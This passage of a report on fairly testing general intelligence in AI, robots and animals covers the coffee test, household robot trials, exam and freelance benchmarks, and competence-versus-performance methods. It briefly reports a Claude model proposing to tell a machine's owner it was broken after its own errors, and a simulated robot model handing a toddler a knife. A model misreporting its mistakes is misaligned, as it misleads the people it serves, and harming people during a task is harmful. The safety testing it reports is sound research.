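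Some of these errors were visual. Claude misidentified things in cluttered pictures but, according to philh, never an object that was the focus of the photograph. Its failure to look around was closer to a failure of thinking. It kept trying to solve the problem with what it had already seen, returning to familiar doors and making do with the saucepan. But a person can look around with almost no effort. Between two of the early photographs, philh walked past the kitchen door, which he could have noticed without turning his head. Claude had to use an instruction for every look, so having philh act as its body may have encouraged the habit he criticised.

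A commenter who gives technical support for industrial equipment suggested putting a person in Claude's place, with the same text and still pictures. The commenter had once spent 20 minutes on a network fault before discovering that the customer's cable was missing. Another reader thought the person should be British, because the reader would not have recognised Douwe Egberts as coffee. The task therefore required cultural knowledge that Claude had but an educated human lacked.

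One commenter estimated from the trial that Claude would succeed half the time at household chores that take a person about a minute and a half. The commenter counted three mistakes from which Claude could not have recovered without help, in a chore that would take an experienced person about seven minutes. If such mistakes occur at random at a steady rate of 3/7 per minute, the chance of working for *t* minutes without one is e<sup>−3*t*/7</sup>, which falls to one half when *t* = (7/3) × ln 2, or about 1.6 minutes. Because the estimate rests on only three mistakes, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 33 seconds to 8 minutes, and the commenter called the data "extremely bad".

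Readers who repeated the exercise with other models got very different results. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview made no real mistakes in an apartment smaller and tidier than philh's. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 took six minutes in a home with the kitchen next to the entrance, and its one plausible failure was not telling the reader to open the kettle before turning on the tap. Another reader reported that two later Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, failed "pretty spectacularly". One of them had the reader press the wrong button on an espresso machine several times, then suggested telling the machine's owner it was broken.

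These were single runs in different homes, so they can't be used to rank the models. But they show that a system with no body can sometimes direct the whole chore. If a robot directed by such a system dropped the cup, the failure would be evidence about the robot's grip.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

A robot must also be able to handle objects. The robotics company Physical Intelligence tested its control model in three kitchens and three bedrooms, in real homes it had not been trained in, and described the results in *π0.5* (2025). A researcher gave a general command, such as to place the dishes in the sink, and the model chose the steps, such as picking up a cup. It consistently put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI, add that the model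 had been trained on data from around 104 homes and often did not succeed on its first try.

Their survey, published in February 2026, grades tasks on a five-step scale from "early research stage" to "production deployment". Tidying a bedroom and folding basic laundry reached the middle step, meaning robots could do them fairly reliably under controlled conditions. Cleaning a kitchen was one step lower, and cooking simple meals was at the bottom. Kitchens vary enormously, and a cook often cannot undo a mistake in timing. Robots were much better at getting around, because small errors matter less. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

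Researchers found that the main obstacle was transfer, which means using a skill with new objects or in new places. Most demonstrations showed a robot doing a task its makers had specially trained it to do, in a setting they had chosen. The coffee test prevents this by putting the robot in a stranger's kitchen.

In September 2026 the American company Figure tested transfer on a larger scale. It rented 30 homes around San Francisco and sent in humanoid robots to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 per cent, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026). Without prior training on recordings of human activity, the same robots succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts. Under the strict scoring rules, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and any safety intervention by a person counted as failure, according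 to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*.

Figure had trained its robots on the three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and the objects were new. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reported that others in the industry denied that the system generalises at all. Whether it does depends partly on what "generalise" means, since the robots did familiar chores in unfamiliar rooms but did not attempt unfamiliar chores. The coffee test demands only the easier kind of transfer, doing a familiar chore in an unfamiliar room. A robot that had practised making coffee in a thousand kitchens could pass in the next one and still be unable to make toast. Hall hoped, however, that building a robot able to learn would be the cheapest way to pass.

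Since the Epoch survey, companies have also shown robots preparing food. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a household robot that took less than eight minutes to serve a breakfast of bread and microwaved chicken in a model apartment in Wuhan in June. In December, *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026) reported on a video, sped up fourfold by the company, of a humanoid making a burger in one continuous take. These demonstrations show that a robot can do the task at least once, but they give no success rate. Stanford's AI Index found that robots failed about 88 per cent of household tasks, according to *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026).

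A robot's success also depends on how the model controlling it is connected to its body. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic gave the same language models control of several robots by several methods. When the models moved a robot arm directly in simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove, the best model completed 5.5 per cent of the tasks and many completed none. The models did far better when they supervised a separate network already trained to turn camera images and instructions into arm movements.

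The models were also too slow. Keeping a legged robot upright in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but a language model issues one every few seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while the model decided what to do. Even so, no model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor. Berman and colleagues concluded that the body and the method of control affect a model's score as much as the choice of model does. For the argument about alien minds, this experiment provides a case of the same mind getting different scores in different bodies.

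### Passing the coursework and attending the classes

A degree involves less handling of objects than making coffee does, and much of the coursework consists of written questions. For the 2024 paper *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*, researchers at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, gave two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, text questions from the assessments of 50 science and engineering courses. They worded the request in eight ways. GPT-4 answered 65.8 per cent correctly on average. For 85.1 per cent of the questions, at least one of the eight wordings produced a correct answer.

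The gap between those two figures reflects the difference between what a system does under particular test conditions (performance) and what it is able to do (competence). The higher figure is too generous as an exam mark, because a student has to hand in one answer without knowing which of eight is right. But the lower figure understates what GPT-4 could do with a well-chosen prompt. GPT-4 would have passed the written assessments of many core courses, and it is now a very old model.

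The EPFL researchers left out projects and any questions that needed more than text, but an engineering student also has to build things. Rivière and Denain considered connecting the cables inside a desktop computer so that it starts, a task that would suit a first-year practical. No robot had attempted the whole task by February 2026. One system had inserted four types of rigid connector without a failure, taking 27 seconds for each, but flexible cables in a cramped case are much harder. A student who could not use their hands would usually get an assistant or a different assignment. If the examiners made the same adjustment for a machine, the task would test whether it knows where the cables go.

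Goertzel's robot must also enrol and "take classes in the same way as humans". Enrolling requires an application, a legal identity and someone to pay the fees, and an admissions office could reject an alien for lacking a school certificate. To attend, a student needs a body that fits in a lecture hall and a mind that works at roughly the speed of human speech. A mind a thousand times slower than ours might understand every lecture from a recording but miss its deadlines.

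Part of the attendance requirement is relevant to intelligence, however. GPT-4 never took the 50 courses. It had already been trained on an enormous quantity of text covering their subjects, and the researchers tested what it had retained. A student who takes a course on fluid mechanics has to learn the subject from that course, then remember it when a later course builds on it. A machine that graduated by attending courses would show that it can learn over several years from the amount of teaching a student gets. An examiner could test this ability without requiring attendance, for instance by teaching the machine a subject that did not exist when its developers trained it.

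### Paid work without hands

Many of the jobs on Nilsson's list, such as dishwasher and roofer's helper, need hands, but remote work does not, because the worker receives and returns files. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) gave AI agents, which are models that can carry out long tasks with software tools, real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including animation, architecture and data analysis. Human evaluators counted an agent's work as a success if they judged that a reasonable client would find it at least as good as the freelancer's.

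The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gave scores of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The agents still had no hands, so the rise came from better models and software. The same improvement would not have raised the score for dishwashing on Nilsson's full list, because that job requires physical work.

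Even remote projects require familiarity with humans. The person who writes the brief leaves out whatever another person would take for granted. A human also evaluates the result, so an animation has to look right and a piece of music has to sound pleasing to people. The methane engineer might fail every architectural project because it had never seen anyone use a staircase, even if it could design excellent buildings for its own people.

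The job test also demands familiarity with particular software and file formats. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes how a writer there asked an AI agent to move an article from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack and to Epoch's own website. The agent transferred some of the article to Substack but handled the footnotes badly. Moving footnotes takes little insight, but it does require familiarity with two programs designed for people with a screen and a mouse. An intelligent newcomer to Earth would make similar mistakes, as many humans do in their first week at a new job.

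The Remote Labor Index is a fair measure of how much freelance work machines can do, since a client who has paid for an article also needs its footnotes. But it is unfair to treat a low score as a sign of low general intelligence, because the score depends on knowing what human clients expect as well as on the ability to solve problems.

A high score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a system that completed every project in the index might still be unable to hold down the corresponding job. A freelance project comes with its brief and materials ready, whereas an employee often has to find out what needs doing and whom to ask. Epoch AI similarly criticizes benchmarks of digital work in general, arguing that their tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation.

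### Whether handling things is part of intelligence

An examiner who gives a candidate hands, or chooses work that needs none, assumes that hands are separate from intelligence. Defenders of the coffee test can reply that dealing with physical things is a large part of intelligence, perhaps the largest, and that removing it makes the test easier but not fairer.

Their best support comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This pattern, in which tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines and vice versa, is known as Moravec's paradox. He explained it by evolution. Our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, so we do both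 without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and it feels difficult because we are not yet very good at it.

Moravec's paradox is still easy to see in robots. In *Robots are finally folding towels*, DeGeurin (2026) ranks folding a single towel among the trickiest things robots have had to learn, ahead of backflips. If Moravec was right, picking up a cup seems trivial only because the brain does so much of the work unconsciously. Treating that work as merely physical would ignore most of what the brain does.

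But an ability can be hard to build without requiring intelligence. Digestion also took a very long time to evolve, and engineers would struggle to build a machine that turns grass into flesh as a cow does, yet nobody concludes that digestion is intelligent. Defenders of these tests need to show that handling objects draws on something we would recognise as understanding.

Experiments with language models give some support to physical tests, because typed tests can miss a failure to connect what a system knows in words with what is in front of it. When philh acted as Claude's hands, Claude failed to notice that the flame was under the wrong burner. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first in writing and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing.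 In control of the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so this rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. But the simulator handled the robot's mechanics, so a better gripper would not have prevented the failure.

How much the paradox proves depends on its cause. A rival to Moravec's explanation is that robots have lacked training data. Language models learned from the text of the internet, but nobody had made an equally large record of how people move their hands. Companies are now making one. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that more than 90,000 people a week send Figure recordings of human activity, which add up to about 35 minutes of experience every second. Other companies pay people to guide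 robots through tasks by remote control. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, a "robot puppeteer" who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee.

Figure's comparison favours this second explanation, since prior training on those recordings was the only change and it raised the robots' score from 9 to 56 per cent. If a shortage of examples accounts for much of the gap, robots' clumsiness reflects what they have had a chance to learn, and is poor evidence that grasping is more fundamental to intelligence than algebra. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also note that OpenAI's Astra, a general-purpose model not built for robots, has beaten the best specialised robot models at manipulating objects. This weakens the paradox but helps the defenders in another way, because it suggests that the kind of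 broad ability we test with words is also useful for handling objects.

People also misjudge which bodily abilities a task requires. The designer of a set of household challenges for robots expected that turning a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter would need a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both by vision alone, after the company trained them on more demonstrations. The designer told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible. The robots succeeded only about half the time across these challenges, according to Rivière and Denain, but a test that required a sense of touch because people rely on it would have excluded them for no reason.

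The defenders' reply justifies testing whether a mind can act in some physical world and learn from what happens there, but not choosing a kitchen for the test. The methane engineer has plenty of practical intelligence, since it repairs pumps and opens valves, but it would still drop the cup. A person paralysed from the neck down might direct a helper through the whole chore better than any current model could, but would fail the coffee test at the first step, entering the house, because the test as written forbids physical help.

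## How researchers compare unlike minds fairly

Psychologists who study babies and animals faced this problem long before anyone tested robots on human tasks. A baby can't answer questions, and an elephant has no fingers. These psychologists rely on the distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced for language in 1965. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows how to conjugate "swim" and has just slipped, whereas an English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

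Before treating a failure as a lack of ability, an examiner should rule out other causes. Babies drop their favourite toys, which could mean that they don't know things fall, or only that they have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore devised a test that needs no hands. They showed babies puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in the air, and timed how long the babies looked. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised.

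Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, but their vocal tracts are unsuited to speaking English. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Nim failed even though he didn't need to speak, so Firestone thinks we can say with more confidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

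### Parrots, elephants and mirrors

In a string-pulling test, a bird has to get food that hangs from its perch on a string. It pulls up a length of string, steps on it to hold it and pulls again. Irene Pepperberg gave this test to four African grey parrots, according to *String-pulling in the Goffin's cockatoo (Cacatua goffiniana)*. The two without language training pulled up the food, and the two that had learned to talk asked the experimenter for it. An examiner who counted only pulling would have failed the talking parrots, although asking was a sensible strategy for them. A bird can also fail because it is clumsy. *Patterned-String Tasks* reports that several researchers think success at string-pulling depends partly on fine motor skill.

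For a long time, elephants seemed to lack insight, the ability to solve a problem suddenly and without trial and error. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011) placed food overhead and out of reach of three elephants to see whether they would use sticks or other objects to get it. Without trying anything else first, a seven-year-old male moved a large plastic cube into position and stood on it. In later tests he fetched the cube from different places and used it to reach other things.

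A stick is an awkward tool for an elephant, which has to hold it in its nose. If the researchers had supplied only sticks, they might have recorded another failure. Their result shows that one elephant could solve the problem, but not how many others could. His behavior is also easier to describe than to label, because researchers define animal "insight" in different ways, as *The irreconcilability of insight* documents.

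Researchers usually test whether an animal recognises itself by putting a mark on its face and giving it a mirror. The animal passes if it touches the mark. The test favours animals that rely on sight, can reach their own faces and care about a mark. *Legal Personhood for Animals* recounts that an elephant named Happy passed it at the Bronx Zoo in a study published in 2006. Macaques have mostly failed it, even after training, although the title of *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* states the opposite.

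Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, tested Asian elephants' awareness of their own bodies without using a mirror. Each elephant had to step onto a mat, pick up a stick tied to it and pass the stick to a person in front of them. An elephant could not pass the stick while standing on the mat, so it had to realise that its own body was in the way. The elephants stepped off significantly more often than in control trials, where they did not need to. This test suits elephants better than the mirror test, but it measures a slightly different ability. An animal could know where its body is without recognising its face, so passing the mat test does not cancel a failure on the mirror test.

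### Fair tests for image classifiers

In *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, a keynote at the AI conference NeurIPS, Mitchell (2025) urged AI researchers to copy the methods of people who study babies and animals. Firestone had already collected examples, mostly from experiments on programs that label images.

Engineers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program gives it a completely different label. The program receives the exact value of every pixel, while a person sees the picture through an eye that blurs it. Some researchers nevertheless took the different responses as evidence that machines and people process images very differently. Elsayed and colleagues made the inputs more alike by passing pictures through a model of the human retina before they reached several programs, then looked for alterations that still fooled the programs. To make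 the programs call a cat a dog, they had to add features that looked doglike to people too. People who saw the altered picture briefly also called it a dog.

In another case the machine was at a disadvantage. Some programs confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". This seems less absurd given that they must choose from a fixed list and can't answer "some stripes". When Firestone and a colleague gave a similar list to people, people chose the program's label more often than they would have by chance.

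Sometimes a fair comparison requires different test materials for people and machines. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply when the piece is below a certain size. Funke and colleagues found that a machine's accuracy also drops sharply when the pieces are chosen using experiments on that machine. Earlier researchers had concluded that people and machines recognise objects in fundamentally different ways, because machines seemed to get worse gradually, but they had tested the machines on pieces chosen using experiments on people.

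Firestone also describes a failure that he could not explain away. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-processing networks to judge simple relations between shapes. The networks easily learned whether one shape was inside another, but they did little or no better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Poor eyesight could not explain people's advantage, and both sides had the same two answers to choose from, so Firestone concluded that the difference was probably deep. The networks are much older than today's models, so the result is weak evidence about current AI.

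Examiners can also distort a comparison by scoring non-humans against an inflated idea of what people can do. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation". A scheme called Brain-Score rates machines by how closely they match human behaviour and brain activity. Firestone expects that a small child would score low on behaviour despite having a human brain.

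### What language models know but fail to show

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models almost entirely in one direction. When a model succeeds, researchers look for a trick, but when it fails, they assume that it lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf call the second habit "auxiliary oversight". They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and leave knowledge out of the definition so that it can apply to machines without treating them as people.

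Hu and Frank tested whether small language models could distinguish "every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "every child have studied". One method was to show a model both sentences and ask which is better English. Another was to compare the probabilities the model assigned to them. Models often did better with the second method, because the first also requires them to understand a question about grammar and answer it in the right form. A child who speaks perfectly might fail the first test for the same reason.

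A model may also fail a problem because it has to answer at once, yet solve it when it can write out intermediate steps, as a student may need pen and paper for a sum. Memorised answers can be a third obstacle. In small networks that learned a form of addition, Nanda and colleagues found that memorised answers could interfere with a general method the network already contained, so that it still gave wrong answers.

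In a study that Millière and Rathkopf describe, Andrew Lampinen reversed an earlier result by giving language models the kind of help that people had received. Lakretz and colleagues had tested both on sentences such as "The dogs that the neighbour with the cat feeds are asleep", in which "are" has to agree with "dogs" and not with the nearer nouns. People beat the models when such clauses were nested. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models saw the sentences with no preparation. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more layers of nesting than the people had faced.

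Fair help is harder to define when researchers disagree about what the task is meant to test. Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people at puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Martha Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet. People did about as well as before, but GPT models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' skill at analogies was not general. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models did badly unless they could run code. A person can look back at the alphabet on the page.

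If a model's performance recovers when it can run code, we know counting was the obstacle. We still have to decide whether finding the next letter in an unfamiliar order is part of making the analogy. Millière and Rathkopf treat it as a separate demand. Someone could reasonably disagree if they think a mind good at analogies must also cope with unfamiliar materials. Designers of AGI tests face the same decision when they choose whether to allow outside tools.

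Millière and Rathkopf also criticise people who dismiss a machine's success because it uses a different method from ours. They judge competence by whether the method is general and flexible. A giant table of memorised sums fails because it can't handle a new sum, while an unfamiliar algorithm that adds any two numbers passes. This standard partly answers Maudlin's demand that a mind work in "appropriately similar ways" to ours, because it specifies a property that matters without defining it by reference to people. They don't object to starting from human abilities, so long as researchers use them as a guide to what to look for and are willing to revise the list.

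### Scoring tasks by their demands

Removing obstacles one at a time is slow, and an examiner has to guess what they are. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure them all in advance. They wrote 18 scales for rating the demands of a question, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which make it harder without requiring more of any ability. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess.

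The length scale exists because test designers often make a question harder by combining several easy ones. A model that gets each sum right 95 per cent of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60 per cent of the time if its errors are independent. The combined question therefore looks like a harder test of arithmetic, even though the individual sums are no harder.

The language model GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people. Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models. For each scale, they plotted how often a model succeeded at each level of demand, using only questions on which no other demand was higher. They fitted an S-shaped curve, roughly

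p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>*k*(*d* − *a*)</sup>),

where *p* is the chance of success, *d* the level of demand, *k* how steeply success falls, and *a* the model's ability. When *d* equals *a*, the model succeeds half the time. The largest Llama model they tested had an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of natural science and answered 62 per cent of the relevant questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding 500 copies of the hardest questions would push the percentage below 40 but leave the ability at 4.3.

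With both sets of numbers, an examiner can trace a failure to a particular demand. Zhou and colleagues imagine a system whose abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question whose demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because the question needs 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2. The table of coffee-making steps earlier in this report is a rough version of the same method, without numbers. Zhou and colleagues' scales cover only written questions, so they can't yet measure the demands of holding a cup.

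The scales also exposed tests that measure the wrong thing. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also required considerable ability on most of the other scales. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, adds that the same model can score above 90 per cent on one "reasoning" test and below 15 per cent on another, because the second is much more demanding.

To test the ratings, Zhou and colleagues used them to predict which questions each model would get right. They scored the predictions with a statistic called AUROC. If we pick at random one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave the first a higher chance of success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Predictions based on the ratings averaged 0.84 for familiar kinds of question, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for whole benchmarks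 that the predictor had never seen. A language model trained on the text of the questions did equally well on the familiar kinds, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks.

These scales reflect the humans who wrote them. The length scale uses the time a competent human would need, and one of the knowledge scales covers what most people in a society pick up from daily life. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the supplement to the *Nature* version that all such lists of abilities are "culture-laden", partly because people have to be able to understand them. The methane engineer might find our hardest spatial problems easy and some of our easiest ones baffling. Its success would then not fall steadily as the demand rose, so the ability we read off the curve would mean little. Examiners would notice this because the ratings would also fail to predict its answers, whereas most human tests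 provide no such warning.

### How examiners can manufacture success

If an examiner keeps adjusting a test until the subject passes, the pass will sometimes mean nothing. A system that guesses at random on a four-option question has about a 90 per cent chance of success if it gets eight tries and the examiner counts the best one, since 1 − (3/4)<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.90. GPT-4's higher score on the engineering questions carries the same risk because it was based on the best of eight wordings.

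Helping a test subject can also reveal the answer. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of Mitchell's keynote, retells the story of Clever Hans, a German horse that tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. He could do this without his trainer present, and an official study in 1904 judged his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been using small changes in the questioner's expression to decide when to stop tapping. Pfungst made these expressions himself even when he tried not to.

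The same control would improve the experiment in which philh acted as Claude's hands. A helper who had never been in the flat could not have hinted at where the kitchen was, even by accident.

Other controls test whether the subject is responding to something irrelevant. Dolphins can't touch a mark on their faces, so researchers have counted turning the marked area towards the mirror as a pass, though critics dispute which movements count. Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues (2022), in *Through the looking glass*, put visible dye around one eye and transparent dye around the other, so that a dolphin reacting only to the feel of the dye would have no reason to favour the visible side. Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, used sham marks for a similar reason. One of their four whales passed one of the initial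 mark tests in a series, which is suggestive but again raises the problem of repeated tries. In *Wild recognition*, Ahmad, Reiderman and colleagues (2025), who ran 135 tests on 51 wild baboons, complain that most mirror studies used very few animals and had no control condition.

Even a well-controlled result can turn out to be wrong. Mitchell describes a 2007 study in which babies watched a wooden shape try to climb a hill. One puppet pushed it up and another pushed it down, and almost all the babies then reached for the helper. The researchers had checked that the babies were not just attracted to upward movement. In 2012 Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top. When they made it bounce in both shows, babies chose each puppet about equally often. Kiley Hamlin, the original study's first author, replied in 2015 that changes to the puppet show might have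 kept babies from seeing what the climber was trying to do. In 2024, 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment with many more babies and found no significant preference.

Hamlin's reply was an appeal to performance, and a defender can always make another one. Such an appeal is worth taking seriously when the defender predicts that a specific change will let the subject pass, and other people can test that prediction. Lampinen's claim about the language models met this standard. A claim that the subject could pass a fairer test meets it only if someone says how to make the test fairer.

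Examiners also have to distinguish removing an obstacle to an ability from teaching that ability. Many image-labelling networks call a picture of a cat with elephant skin an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures whose textures gave no clue to the object, and these networks called the same picture a cat. Firestone presents this as a case in which machines could already use shape but had no need to. It is better evidence that such networks can learn to use shape, because the new training changed what they had learned. The distinction matters less if a definition of AGI counts the ability to learn, but a test based on that definition should measure how much teaching the system needed.

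The best protection against a misleading score is to look at how the subject got its answer. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which Mitchell co-wrote, used 480 puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The models had to state the rule as well as draw the grid. OpenAI's o3, which received the colours as numbers, got 76 per cent of the grids right, slightly more than the 73 per cent for people, who saw pictures. But about 27 per cent of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size and then by the arbitrary number the designers had used for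 their colour.

When the models had to work from pictures, their grid scores understated their grasp of the ideas, rather than overstating it as in the first test. Only 29 per cent of o3's grids were correct, but it stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the puzzles. It often understood the puzzle but got something like the size of the grid wrong.

The comparison with people is still uneven, because people saw the puzzles in colours while the models received them as numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take the same shortcuts if they had to solve the puzzles from numbers, and that nobody has tested this.

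## Averaging performance over all computable environments

Examiners who remove obstacles one at a time still start with a human task and adapt it for other minds. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter started with mathematics. They wanted one scale for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. They condensed dozens of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then translated each phrase into mathematics, producing a formula that does not mention humans.

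### Agents, environments and rewards

The agent is whatever the examiners are testing, and the environment is anything it acts on. At each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. In Legg and Hutter's example, someone repeatedly tosses two coins while a player guesses how many will land heads. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and a correct guess earns a reward of 1. If the coins are fair, the player should always guess one head, but a good player who noticed that they were biased would change the guess.

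Formally, the agent π is a rule that gives the probability of each next action, given everything that has happened so far. The environment μ is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. Neither rule specifies what the agent is made of, so π can describe a program or a person pressing keys.

Legg and Hutter could not assume that every agent understands instructions, so they copied animal trainers, who reward the right behaviour until the animal works out what they want. An agent's only fixed aim is to collect reward, but an environment can attach the reward to almost anything, such as winning at chess. They acknowledge the drawback that an agent may score badly because it never discovered what the task was.

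Legg and Hutter also had to decide how to add up rewards over time. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round and never improves. Another averages 0.2 for 80 rounds while it explores, then earns 1 in every round. The first leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000. Researchers often discount future rewards at a fixed rate, but then the ranking depends on the rate. Legg and Hutter instead admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, however long the interaction lasts. One such environment might give 1/2 for a correct first answer, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third and so on. Each environment therefore determines how much early success counts relative to late success. The value V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect from environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.

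### Why simple environments count for more

Legg and Hutter defined the "wide range of environments" as every environment that a computer program could simulate. An environment may behave randomly, like a coin toss, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities. They excluded all other environments because no computer could run a test in them and most would have no pattern to learn.

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Equal weights above zero would add up to infinity, and weights of zero would give every agent a score of zero. The weights must have a finite sum, and because only finitely many programs have any given length, they must shrink towards zero as the programs get longer. But this requirement does not determine how fast they shrink, and someone could still give a large weight to a complicated environment they favour.

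Legg and Hutter filled the gap with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. IQ tests already reward this preference. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, a sensible person answers 10, although the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Good reasoning can still end badly, as in another of their examples, where a man points to $10 notes one at a time and hands over each note when the player says "yes". When the player says "yes" to the thirteenth, the man shoots the player. "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, so a test should judge an agent by how well its bets do on average, not by one outcome. If simple environments carry more weight, agents that bet on simple patterns will do better on average.

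Legg and Hutter measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing on a chosen universal computer, the reference machine. A trillion zeros have a low K because a short loop can print them. A trillion random digits almost certainly have a high K, because no program much shorter than the digits will print them. An environment's K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and its weight is 2<sup>−K</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight.

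These weights have a finite sum only because the programs are restricted. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* bits, so if every string were a program describing a different environment, each length would contribute a total weight of 1 and the sum would be infinite. Legg and Hutter therefore used a reference machine on which no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total from exceeding 1. For example, if "0" is a program, no other program can start with 0, so it uses up half the available weight. If "10" is also a program, it uses up another quarter.

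The universal intelligence of an agent, written Υ (upsilon), is the weighted sum

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ),

taken over all computable environments with a total reward of at most 1. Since neither the total weight nor any V can exceed 1, Υ always lies between 0 and 1. K measures how complicated an environment is, which is different from how difficult it is. An environment with very complicated behaviour is easy if it pays the full reward whatever the agent does.

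### Three environments and two agents

Suppose there are only three environments, two simple patterns with complexities of 2 and 5 bits and a board game with a complexity of 10 bits. (A real board game would need many more bits, but small numbers keep the arithmetic short.) A learner adapts to the simple patterns but is poor at the board game. A specialist plays the game perfectly and does almost nothing else.

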